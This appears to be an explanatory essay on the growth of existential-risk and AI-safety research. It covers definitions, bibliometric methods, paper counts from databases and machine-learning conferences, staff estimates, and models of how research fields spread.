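# Academic research on AI risk: how it grew and how few people it depends on

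## What existential risk research and AI safety research are

Existential risk research is the academic study of events that could end the human species or permanently wreck its prospects, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence (AI). AI safety research is work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. Both fields study whether advanced AI could cause human extinction or something comparable. Existential risk research also includes work unrelated to AI, such as estimating the odds of a volcanic super-eruption, and AI safety research includes work unrelated to extinction, such as making warehouse robots stop reliably.

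A few philosophers and scientists gave existential risk research its present form in the early 2000s, and machine-learning researchers have since joined them in much larger numbers. Estimates of how many people do this work depend on what counts as part of the field.

### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its standard meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by scope, which can be personal, local or global, and by intensity for each person affected, which can be endurable or terminal. A car theft is personal and endurable. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, with an outcome that "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently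 and drastically curtail its potential".

The second half of that definition covers catastrophes short of extinction, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation, even if millions of people survived. Bostrom treats probability as subjective, so he counts the first atomic test as an existential risk. Some people worried beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and although this is physically impossible, people at the time could not be sure.

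Global catastrophic risk is the wider and looser category. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković brought the term into use with an edited volume in 2008, applying it to risks with the potential "to inflict serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), a review of the literature on both kinds of risk, calls this the most widely cited definition and perhaps the vaguest. The definition sets no threshold for "serious" and leaves open whether humanity recovers. Catastrophes of this kind have already happened, including wars and plagues, according to the Oxford Martin School's page on *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

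A world war fought with conventional weapons would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Bostrom classes it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. He classes a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade the same way. If that empire were worldwide and permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe, even if it treated people no worse from day to day.

Schuster and Woods (2021) object to this way of sorting risks in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*. They argue that Bostrom defines existential risk so narrowly that no atrocity in recorded history qualifies, and they quote his remark that such events are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". They also argue that the definition should include genocide, because its perpetrators aim to permanently change what human beings can be. Bostrom had written that calling a risk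 endurable does not make it acceptable or minor, which answers the charge that the definition ranks suffering but not their complaint that people who study existential risk have largely ignored the scholarship on genocide.

### AI safety, AI ethics and AI governance

AI ethics research covers fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI systems. AI governance research covers the laws, institutions and policies that steer the development and use of AI. Some of the papers that Jehn and colleagues describe show that research does not divide neatly into safety, ethics and governance.

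Armstrong and colleagues (2016) modelled a race in which several teams build AI and each can trade safety for speed. This is safety research because the harm is a catastrophic accident, but it is also governance research, since the model is about competition between organisations and the obvious remedies would be agreements and regulation.

Bullock (2019) examined problems with AI systems that officials use in governing and in bureaucratic decisions. This work could be classed as governance research because it concerns public institutions, or as ethics research because a citizen who receives a wrong decision will want to know who is responsible for it. If such a system wrongly cut off the income of thousands of families, many people would call the harm serious, and work to prevent it would then count as safety research too.

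Transparency is the study of how to make an AI system's workings open to inspection. Critch and Krueger (2020) include it among possible remedies for existential risk from AI. It is also one of the terms AI ethics researchers use to define their field. Two researchers could publish similar work on transparency and say they belong to different fields.

Most of the difficulty in defining the field comes from the word "serious". The field is small if the word covers only threats to humanity's survival, but many times larger if it also covers wrongful arrests and denied loans, which brings in much of AI ethics. Both usages are acceptable, but headcounts based on different ones are hardly comparable.

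### From nuclear war to *Superintelligence*

Nuclear weapons made human extinction a practical concern. Atomic scientists warned of the danger after the Second World War, and Bertrand Russell and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament organized mass protests over it. During the Cold War, academics wrote extensively about the strategy and politics of nuclear war. In 2002 Bostrom called this literature vast and said he had nothing to add to it.

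That literature dealt with one hazard, whereas Bostrom's paper listed nuclear war alongside engineered viruses, self-replicating nanotechnology and a "badly programmed superintelligence". It argued that all of them share features that make ordinary risk management ineffective. Societies usually learn about dangers by trial and error, but they might not survive a first error with these. The short passage on AI gave the example of a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and converts the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

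Bostrom, then in Yale's philosophy department, presented an early version of the paper in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation devoted mainly to nanotechnology. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the finished text in March 2002. The 2008 volume, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, had a more established publisher, Oxford University Press. It had a foreword by the astronomer Martin Rees and, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's page on the book, about 25 expert contributors. Its chapters ranged from natural catastrophes to totalitarianism and general AI. A reviewer wrote in *Disaster Prevention and Management* in 2009 that people in the hazards field get used to thinking about the unthinkable, "but maybe not to the same extent".

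Bostrom devoted a whole book, *Superintelligence* (2014), to the dangers of AI. By then, research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun studying existential risk. Jehn and colleagues find that scholars cite *Superintelligence* more often than the 2002 paper, the 2008 volume or *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord's survey of the main threats to humanity.

### Human extinction and the dung beetle

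Bostrom complained from the start that scholars neglected existential risks. In 2002 he wrote that they had produced more work on the life habits of the dung fly than on these risks. In a 2013 essay he reported that a search of Scopus, a large database of academic publications, returned 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on "human extinction".

Schuster and Woods ran a similar search in March 2020 and found 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction. Both counts were at least double Bostrom's, and the ratio was still about twenty to one. But the same search returned 7,166 papers on genocide, and specific dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics also have large literatures. They concluded that Bostrom had found few papers because he searched for his own vocabulary, which few others used. Some of their counter-evidence is weak. In JSTOR, a database mainly of the humanities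 and social sciences, they report 66,809 results for "human extinction", more than for "genocide", which suggests that the search engine matched the two words separately.

A 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as efficiently as possible, shows how easily such results change. *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction* counted Google Scholar results since 2018 and found 1,830 for dung beetles and 449 for "human extinction". Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" to the search raised the 449 to 940, and adding asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts raised it to 1,180. Excluding bare citations lowered the dung beetle count to 1,080, below the count for the broadened extinction search. In a sample that the writer read, the dung beetle papers were on topic, but many of the others were physics papers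 or otherwise unrelated to catastrophe.

Dung beetle research is also less trivial than the joke suggests. *Spatial and temporal trends in dung beetle research* (Hemmings et al., 2025) points out that livestock graze about 26% of the planet's ice-free land, and that dung beetles return nutrients to its soil, disperse seeds and serve as cheap indicators of an ecosystem's health. Farmers and conservation agencies therefore have reasons to want this research now.

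The comparison supports only the claim that in 2013 very few academics published under the heading of human extinction, while far more published on a subject with obvious practical users. It doesn't measure how much the world knew about the things that might kill everyone, or how much governments spent on preventing them.

### What makes a subject an academic field

Besides papers, a research field needs jobs that pay people to work on the subject for years, journals whose reviewers can judge the work, conferences where researchers can meet, and training for newcomers. It also needs some shared texts, so that each paper does not have to begin by explaining its subject.

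As a field, existential risk research is strongest in its shared texts. Jehn and colleagues divide the literature into ten clusters, on topics from climate change to food security, and find that most clusters link back to the foundational works, probably by citing their definitions. An anthology of key texts appeared in 2024. The field also has research posts, though many of its most prolific authors work at a few specialised institutes, one of which has closed.

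Jehn and colleagues find no journal that covers the full breadth of the subject. *Futures* serves only the cluster of foundational and conceptual work, and *AI & Society* serves only the clusters on AI and on reasoning about risk, although both stand out in the overall totals. A food-security researcher and an AI researcher can therefore both work on global catastrophe for a decade without ever submitting to the same journal. The review recommends new conferences and possibly new journals.

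The evidence on researcher training is thin. In the 2019 forum post, the writer complained that few classes taught the subject and that hardly anyone had listed its open questions, but this is one person's impression. By these criteria, existential risk research looks like a partly formed field. AI safety research is better placed because its technical side can use computer science's existing doctoral programmes and conferences.

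### How researchers map a field

The finding about journals comes from bibliometrics, the quantitative study of publications, their authors and their references. A bibliometric study begins with a corpus, the set of documents it analyses. Hemmings and colleagues built theirs by searching two databases for "dung beetle" and several scientific names, then adding a library of their own. They collected 7,767 records and had 4,145 articles after removing duplicates. Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk".

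The choice of search terms determines which papers a corpus can include. The corpus that Jehn and colleagues built omits any paper on making AI systems reliable that never uses either phrase, however relevant, and they say the relevant literature is much larger than their corpus. Nuclear war does not form its own cluster there despite decades of study, quite possibly because its specialists have never needed the newer terms. The search terms also bring in irrelevant papers, such as medical papers that call an illness an existential risk to the patient, and the team had to read titles and abstracts to remove such groups.

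Once there is a corpus, researchers need a way to tell which documents belong together. Bibliographic coupling treats two documents as similar when their reference lists overlap. A co-authorship network ignores references and joins two researchers when they have written a paper together. An invented example with four papers and five authors shows how differently the two methods can picture the same work:

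| Paper | Authors | References |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana and Ben | Bostrom 2002; two books on arms races |
| 2 | Chen | Bostrom 2002; the same two books on arms races |
| 3 | Ben and Dora | Bostrom 2002; two studies of biased algorithms |
| 4 | Dora and Emil | Bostrom 2002; the same two studies of biased algorithms |

The coupling map has four dots, one for each paper, and a line between any two papers that share references. Every paper cites Bostrom, so every dot is linked to every other. Jehn and colleagues reduce the effect of such widely shared references by dividing the weight of each shared reference by the number of times the whole corpus cites it. Bostrom's paper has four citations, so it adds only 1/4 to each line. Each book on arms races has two citations and adds 1/2. The line between papers 1 and 2 has a strength of 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.25, as does the line between papers 3 and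 4. Every other line has a strength of 0.25. Software that looks for densely linked groups would report two clusters, one on arms races and one on biased algorithms.

Such clusters show what authors read, not what they believe. The AI cluster that Jehn and colleagues found includes papers that warn of extinction and papers that argue these warnings overstate the danger.

The co-authorship network has five dots, one for each person. Ana is linked to Ben, Ben to Dora, and Dora to Emil. Chen has no links, although his paper has exactly the same references as Ana and Ben's. If Ana, Ben and Chen are safety researchers and Dora and Emil work on ethics, two of the three links join members of the same group. The network's homophily is the share of such links, here two thirds. Ben and Dora are bridge authors, researchers through whom many of the shortest paths between two communities run. If Ben gave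 up research, Ana would lose her only route to the ethics side, but the coupling map would not change, because his papers and their references would still be there.

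## How many papers and researchers there are, and how they are counted

Counts of AI safety papers differ by a factor of more than a hundred. By one count, three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 101 papers on AI safety in 2023. A much broader count of English-language research implies about 15,000 articles that year. Both can be right because they define AI safety differently and cover different sets of publications.

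People have counted papers and researchers in four main ways: by searching for a phrase, by training a classifier on examples, by having a language model read abstracts, and by adding up staff. The first method measures existential risk research in general. The other three measure AI safety, with some definitions much broader than others.

### Searching for a phrase

On 3 July 2024, Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex by title, abstract and, where available, full text. The search returned 3,437 documents.

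A full-text search picks up papers that mention a phrase only in passing, so the team narrowed the list in stages. They removed documents that shared at most one reference with the main body of literature, and clusters of five documents or fewer. After reading titles and abstracts, they dropped eight clusters that most of the team judged irrelevant. They then read more closely and removed three more small clusters that had hardly any relevant documents. "Existential risk" caused more of these false hits than "global catastrophic risk", a phrase that few people outside the field use.

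Filtering by shared references can discard relevant papers, because a paper on human extinction from a discipline with its own separate literature may share no references with the rest. The team therefore went through the unconnected documents by hand and restored a small selection to the review.

The literature grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. That is an average growth of about 23% a year, or a doubling every three years and four months. The rate is approximate because the starting figure is small and rounded. Starting from 8 documents would make it 25%, and starting from 12 would make it 21%.

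Output grew unevenly, dipping in 2020 although scientific publishing as a whole did not. Papers on pandemics increased that year while every other cluster shrank or stayed the same size, and Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers had switched to COVID-19. The mix of subjects also changed. Foundational and governance papers made up much of the literature before 2010, and the cluster on food security only began in 2015.

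Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that these yearly figures still include some irrelevant documents. To check the trend, they compared it with a bibliography by Shackelford and colleagues (2020), who combined machine learning with crowd-sourcing and included only articles that researchers had tagged by hand as relevant. That bibliography shows a similar rise, so passing mentions and medical papers probably don't explain the growth.

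A phrase search counts changes in vocabulary as new research. A climate scientist who wrote about "worst-case warming" in 2010 might call the same work research on existential risk today. Nobody has measured how much of the growth comes from such changes. AI is also only one of the ten clusters, so this method finds well under 150 papers a year on existential risk from AI.

### Training a classifier on a broad definition

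A classifier can find relevant papers even if they have no phrase in common. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, built one to track AI safety research across the scientific literature.

ETO defines AI safety research as work to ensure that AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". The definition covers alignment with human values, but also explainability, unwanted bias, resistance to corrupted data, and testing in the settings where systems are used. A study of whether a credit-scoring system discriminates by race would count, because ETO assumes its designers didn't intend any discrimination. So would a study of how to stop a self-driving car from hitting people.

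The same definition excludes a lot of work that existential risk researchers care about. ETO leaves out indirect effects, such as the possibility that widespread use of AI might eventually destabilise some governments. It usually also leaves out arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean, research agendas, and studies of the field itself. Public policy research is less likely to qualify even when it discusses AI safety, so the count probably misses much of AI governance research. Semafor, reporting on ETO's first count, noted that some people in the field had criticised the widening of "AI safety" beyond existential risk, while others had praised it.

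ETO's *Documentation* describes how staff labelled 2,806 articles for the classifier as relevant or irrelevant, based on their titles and abstracts. Other researchers independently relabelled 256 of them, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. That is modest, since two people guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would agree about half the time. The boundary of the field is uncertain even for people working from the same written definition.

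ETO then wrote 83 simple rules for recognising relevant articles. Most were based on keywords, text patterns or publication dates, and the rest on groups of similarly worded articles. ETO used the rules to assign provisional labels to a larger set of articles, including 15,000 that nobody had read, and trained a statistical model on those labels. Finally, it ran the model on the English-language AI articles in its corpus, which holds more than 280 million scholarly articles on all subjects.

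Among articles that staff had labelled, 73.1% of those the classifier flagged were relevant (its precision), and it found 79.8% of the relevant ones (its recall). Wrongly flagged articles raise the total and missed articles lower it, so the two errors partly cancel out. If the classifier flags 45,000 articles, about 33,000 of them are relevant. Those 33,000 are about 80% of all relevant articles, so the true total would be about 41,000. The count of 45,000 would then be less than 10% too high, even though more than a quarter of the flagged articles are irrelevant.

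That correction works only if the labelled articles resemble the whole corpus, and they probably don't. ETO took some of them from AI safety conferences and workshops, where relevant papers are far more common than in AI research at large. The whole corpus therefore has a larger share of irrelevant papers that the classifier could count by mistake, so the true total could be lower than 41,000.

The figure of 45,000 articles comes from ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023 and puts AI safety at about 2% of AI research. Annual output grew 312% between 2018 and 2023, an average of about 33% a year. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, found about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, growth of 315% and the same 2% share. The share barely moved because AI research as a whole was also growing quickly.

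ETO has since published data for 2019 to 2024. Authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829 AI safety articles, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The Chinese figures, 6,772 articles and 12%, imply the same total. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine over those years, roughly 10% of all AI research. At that share, there would be about 2 million AI articles in total, and just under 3% of them would be on AI safety. The same update reports more than 130,000 articles on large language models.

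All these totals leave out research published only in Chinese and research that companies don't publish. The newest year in each edition is also incomplete because catalogues take time to add recent papers, which makes growth look slower than it was.

### Having a language model read abstracts

In machine learning, conferences fill much of the role that journals have in other fields. Reviewers assess full papers, and the best-known conferences accept 20 to 30% of submissions. A count published in 2026 covers every paper that three of these conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, have accepted since 2019.

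DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, sorted the 55,794 papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The first was AI safety, defined here as work on the most advanced AI systems and on misalignment, the problem of systems pursuing goals that people did not intend. The second was truthfulness, reliability and explainability, the third was ethics and fairness, and the fourth was general capabilities, which included everything else. This definition of safety is much narrower than ETO's, which would include most of the second and third classes. The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

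| Year | AI safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers accepted at these conferences grew 83-fold, from 9 in 2019 to 744 in 2025, slightly more than doubling each year on average. Over the same period, accepted papers on all topics grew from 2,701 to 12,249, or about 30% a year, so safety's share grew about 60% a year. Had that share stayed at its 2019 level, the conferences would have accepted about 41 safety papers in 2025.

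The average growth rate depends heavily on the 2019 count, which is only nine papers. If the model had missed nine others from that year, average yearly growth would fall from a factor of 2.1 to about 1.9. Growth was also uneven, with one very large jump from 101 papers in 2023 to 370 in 2024. The number roughly doubled the following year.

The 2026 total leaves out NeurIPS, which has not yet taken place, so it is not comparable with the 2025 total of 744 papers from all three conferences. The share of papers that are about safety is easier to compare, because it has been similar at the three conferences.

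#### What the conference papers are about

Four topics account for almost three quarters of the safety papers. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has 657 papers. Alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as people intend, has 457. Adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to cause errors, has 298, and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses, has 286.

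Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Papers on deception by AI systems and on tests for dangerous capabilities were almost absent in the early years, and there are still only 34 on deception and 55 on dangerous capability tests. The count from these conferences includes only 9 papers on control, which is about limiting the damage an untrustworthy AI system could do, and 2 on the welfare of AI systems.

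Many of these papers aim to make current models more dependable, and the count doesn't show how many concern human extinction. Its compilers considered scoring each paper for relevance to existential risk. They found that language models did this poorly and that even people could disagree.

The count also depends heavily on the line between interpretability and explainability. Interpretability is classed as safety here and explainability is not, although both fields study why a model produces its outputs. A slightly different instruction to the language model could move many papers from one class to the other. The compilers published their instructions and the model's reasoning for every paper, so readers can check doubtful cases, but unlike ETO they gave no precision or recall figures.

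#### Who is behind them

The compilers also searched the full texts for links to dedicated safety organisations, meaning organisations, training programmes and funders whose stated purpose includes reducing risks from advanced AI. They listed these, along with the large AI companies and some academic institutes, and looked for the names in each paper's first page and acknowledgements. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or only a mention.

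About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a confirmed link to the listed organisations. The proportion fell from about a third for 2019 to 2025 combined to 16% in 2026 (150 of 954). In 2019 alone it was 5 of 9, but that is too few papers to draw much from. These organisations publish more every year, but most of the recent growth has come from researchers with no visible connection to them.

The ranking of organisations depends on how papers are credited. When each paper is credited only to the organisation presumed to have led the work, MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, ranks first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Counting every affiliation puts the companies ahead, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

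The rules for primary credit favoured MATS and Mila. A training programme such as MATS could get credit from an acknowledgement alone, and Mila sometimes got it when its members had only co-written or mentored a paper. Companies got primary credit only for papers they led. These rules partly explain the gap between the two rankings, which also reflects how often company researchers contribute to papers that others lead.

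Open Philanthropy is the philanthropic funder acknowledged in the most papers (120), followed by the Long-Term Future Fund (10) and the Future of Life Institute (8). The figures for organisations and funders are minimums. The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, and they could not retrieve 45 of the 2026 ICML papers because the titles had changed.

The largest omission is everything outside the main programmes of the three conferences. Safety researchers publish much of their work as preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts. Some of the measured growth may therefore come from people submitting to conferences the kind of work they would once have posted online. The compilers describe their results as a measure of how far AI safety has become part of mainstream AI research, and they don't claim to measure the whole field.

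### Counting responsible AI papers

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* gives a very different growth rate at some of the same conferences. It counts papers on "responsible AI", which it divides into privacy and data governance, fairness and bias, transparency and explainability, and security and safety. The count covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the general AI conference AAAI, and two specialised conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI, AIES and FAccT.

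The six conferences accepted 329 responsible AI papers in 2019, 992 in 2023 and 1,521 in 2025. That is an average increase of 29% a year, almost exactly as fast as ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS grew over the same period, so responsible AI has stayed at about 8% of papers at those three conferences since 2019. In 2025 it made up 67% of papers at FAccT and 55% at AIES.

Responsible AI's share of papers held steady while safety papers multiplied, which seems odd because the category includes safety. In 2019, the category made up 8% of accepted papers at the three conferences, or about 216. If those included all 9 papers in the narrower safety count, 207 were on other topics. In 2025, its share came to about 950 papers, and subtracting all 744 safety papers leaves 206. Research on fairness, privacy and explainability would then not have grown, even though the conferences more than quadrupled in size.

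That is hard to believe, since Stanford HAI reports more papers on all four of its topics in 2025 than in 2023. More likely, its count omits many papers that the language model classed as safety, such as work on training models to follow human intentions. At least under the narrower definition, safety research grew faster than the field, despite the flat 8%.

### Counting people

Paper counts are a poor guide to how many people do the work, because the number of authors per paper and the number of papers per author both vary widely. The usual alternative is to estimate staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time.

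One person estimated in September 2025 that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), with about 600 in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same person's 2022 estimate was 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

The compiler used web searches and an AI research tool to list as many relevant organisations as he could find. He then looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and made what he called an intuitive guess at how many people worked on safety. The technical list in one version has 70 entries and 645 FTEs, of which 620 were still active. They include 50 at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The non-technical list has 45 entries and 489 FTEs. Its largest entries are the European AI Office with 50 and the Centre for the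 Governance of AI with 40.

Readers quickly found both undercounts and overcounts in the list. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, while the list gave 10. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Several Chinese groups were missing. Among the overcounts, Apart Research, a small safety organisation, appeared twice, and a member of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed full-time equivalents did relevant work.

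A more basic objection was that the estimate counts the staff of organisations associated with AI safety, so it may miss a computer scientist who works only on AI safety but in an ordinary university department. The compiler accepted this. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, as the compiler discovered organisations that had already existed then. If that pattern continues, the true total could be one and a half to two times the current estimate.

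The conference papers support the idea of an undercount. In 2026, 804 of the 954 safety papers with retrievable texts had no link to a listed organisation. If each had four authors and each author wrote two of them, that would make about 1,600 people, more than the whole headcount. The figures of four authors and two papers are invented for this example. Most of these people probably spend only part of their time on safety, so they would add far fewer than 1,600 FTEs, but a headcount of organisations will still miss most of them.

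The growth figures are even less reliable, because the data assume that every organisation had its present staff from the day it opened. For example, they count 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, when the company had only just started. This inflates the early years and makes growth look slower. A curve fitted to the technical list rises by 21% a year from 2010 to 2025. The model shows about 50 people in 2015, but one reader who was around at the time recalled 30 at most. If there were 30, average growth to 620 people in 2025 would be 35% a year instead of 29%.

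Comparing the two published estimates instead overstates growth, because the later lists include organisations that the earlier ones missed. In these estimates, technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, or grew by 26% a year, and non-technical staff increased fivefold. Some of the growth is clearly real, since organisations that opened in 2023 or later account for about 240 of the 620 technical FTEs. Google Scholar profiles give a rough check on the governance side. The number labelled "AI governance" rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025, although researchers choose their own labels and can easily add one.

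### Comparing the counts for 2023

The year 2023 is the most recent that all of these methods cover reasonably well. Two of the figures below, ETO's article count and the staff count, are derived. ETO gives no total for 2023 alone, but its data allow two estimates. It counts 45,000 articles over six years, and if output rose by the same 33% every year, about 13,600 of them appeared in 2023. Comparing ETO's two editions gives about 17,000. The total rose by about 15,000 between the edition covering 2017–2022 and the one covering 2018–2023. If the rest of the corpus did not change, that increase equals the number of articles from 2023 minus the roughly 2,200 from 2017. The staff figure assumes steady growth between the estimates for 2022 and 2025.

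| What is counted | Where | Number in 2023 | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety papers, narrow definition | Three machine-learning conferences | 101 | 109% (2019–2025) |
| Documents using "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" | OpenAlex, all subjects | More than 150 | 23% (2010–2023) |
| Responsible AI papers | Six AI conferences | 992 | 29% (2019–2025) |
| AI safety articles, very broad definition | English-language research | About 14,000 to 17,000 | 33% (2018–2023) |
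| Staff of AI safety organisations | Organisations' own websites and LinkedIn | About 550 FTEs | 40% (2022–2025) |

The count of about 15,000 papers is roughly 150 times the count of 101 because it uses a broader definition and covers more venues. At 8% of accepted papers, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS would have had about 530 responsible AI papers in 2023, so the broader definition alone gives about five times as many papers as AI safety in the narrow sense. The remaining factor of about 28 comes mainly from including journals, preprints and smaller meetings worldwide. This breakdown is approximate, because Stanford HAI includes privacy research and ETO mostly does not.

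The total therefore depends more on which venues are counted than on which definition is used. ETO's *The state of global AI research* counts about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022, an average of 200,000 a year, whereas the three conferences accepted 6,619 papers in 2023. These conferences are a prominent but small and unusually selective part of AI research.

The phrase search and the narrow conference count produced similar numbers by coincidence. The phrase search includes papers on asteroids and food supplies that mention existential risk, while the conference count includes papers on the internal workings of language models that may not mention it. A paper could appear in both, but most probably appear in only one.

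The growth rate also depends on how the field is defined. Research on making AI systems fair, explainable and reliable was already well established in 2019 and has grown at about the same pace as AI research overall. Research on the misalignment of advanced systems was almost absent from the main conferences in 2019 and has grown several times faster. Staff numbers at safety organisations have risen more slowly than the number of misalignment papers at those conferences, which fits the evidence that most of the new authors work elsewhere.

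## What made academic attention grow

Most of the growth in papers on the misalignment of advanced AI came after 2022. People usually attribute it to an event, such as a conference, an open letter or the release of ChatGPT, but many other things were changing at the same time, so timing alone doesn't show that the event caused the growth. Two general accounts of how research fields grow, one mathematical and one sociological, suggest what else to look for.

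### Ideas that spread by contact

Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, treat a new idea like an infection. They adapt a standard model of epidemics, which divides a community of N researchers into four groups:

| Group | Who is in it | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| S (susceptible) | People who could take up the idea but have not met it | dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N |
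| E (exposed) | People who are learning the idea but have not published on it | dE/dt = βSI/N − κE − ρEI/N |
| I (infected) | People who publish on the idea and can pass it on | dI/dt = κE + ρEI/N − γI |
| R (recovered) | People who have stopped publishing on it | dR/dt = γI |

The term ΛN is the supply of newcomers, such as doctoral students, which grows with the community. Each adopter would expose β people a year if everyone else were susceptible. Only a share S/N of the community is susceptible, so all the adopters together expose βSI/N people a year. Exposed researchers begin to publish at the rate κ, after an average apprenticeship of 1/κ years. Repeated contact with adopters can shorten that wait, and the term ρEI/N represents this effect. Adopters drop the topic at the rate γ, after an average of 1/γ years.

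The terms with κ and ρ only move people between E and I, so they cancel when the two equations are added, leaving d(E + I)/dt = (βS/N − γ)I. The number of people learning or using the idea therefore rises as long as (β/γ) × (S/N) is greater than 1. Epidemiologists call β/γ the reproductive number, or R₀. It is the number of people one adopter would recruit before dropping the topic if nobody else had heard of it. Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so the condition is that R₀ is greater than 1. If each adopter recruits one person every two years and stays for four years, R₀ is 2, and the number of people learning or using the idea rises until only half the community is still susceptible.

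The team fitted the model to the number of authors in six fields outside AI. R₀ ranged from 1.9 for prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease, to 64 for cosmological inflation, a theory of the early universe. How long researchers stayed in a field often mattered more than how quickly they recruited others. Each carbon nanotube researcher recruited only about one person a year but stayed in the field for about ten years, so its R₀ was close to 10.

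These close fits are weaker evidence than they seem. Most of the curves are smooth and rising, and the model has nine quantities that can be adjusted to match them. For cosmological inflation, the fit barely depended on the contact rate, so the R₀ of 64 is hard to trust. For quantum computing, the team had to make the supply of newcomers start in 1990, which adds an outside event to a model of spread by contact. The team also says it would need career data to tell whether a field grew by recruiting newcomers or by converting people who already worked in related fields.

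The number of papers in a field can also grow faster than the number of authors. Once quantum computing was gaining about 1,000 new authors a year, twice as many new authors came with about 2.6 times as many new papers. In prion research, twice as many new authors came with only 1.7 times as many.

### Intellectual movements

The contagion model doesn't explain why some ideas get more contacts than others. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) looks for the reasons in how researchers organise. The theory covers movements in which groups pursue a research programme against resistance from others in their field. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers are unhappy with the field's main direction. It is more likely to succeed if it can get funding, jobs and prestige, and if its members can spend time with possible recruits in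 places such as laboratories, conferences and retreats. Members also have to present their ideas in a way that fits what other researchers already care about.

In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed Frickel for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation that Muehlhauser then ran. Frickel said many scientists wrongly believe that the best new ideas drive science. He thought an idea wins when its "champions strategically organize support" for it. So at least one leader of the young field had studied the sociology of movements before AI safety had much of a following in universities.

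The theory is easier to illustrate than to test, because almost any successful field will turn out, in hindsight, to have had some prestigious supporters, some money and some conferences. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a post on the philosophy of social science blog Understanding Society, objects that the theory mostly lists favourable conditions and gives little detail on how they produce change in particular cases. Frickel himself told Muehlhauser that case studies cannot establish general patterns, and he wanted comparisons across disciplines and countries.

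The two accounts are compatible. In the contagion model, conferences and good framing raise β, the rate of successful contacts, while secure jobs lower γ by keeping people on the topic longer.

### A list of events and a set of paper counts

In 2026 one person published a genealogy of AI safety, a table of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026 that gives each event's year, actor, research direction and source, and the author's confidence in the entry. The table is much denser for recent years because the author searched recent primary sources in more detail, so it is useful for dates but unreliable as a measure of activity. It contains nine events for 2005 to 2013 and, excluding grants, 82 for 2024 to mid-2026. Philosophy and strategy fall from 67% of events in the earliest period to 6% in the latest, but the earlier figure represents only six of nine events.

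The author also counted papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review. For each count, the author searched titles and abstracts for a set of phrases, using the same rules for every year since 2015. The author also ran a search that combined many safety phrases, counting each paper once.

| Year | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Mechanistic interpretability | Combined safety search |
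|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | | 34 | |
| 2021 | 25 | 69 | 351 |
| 2022 | 43 | 81 | 427 |
| 2023 | 275 | 125 | 890 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 257 | 2,191 |
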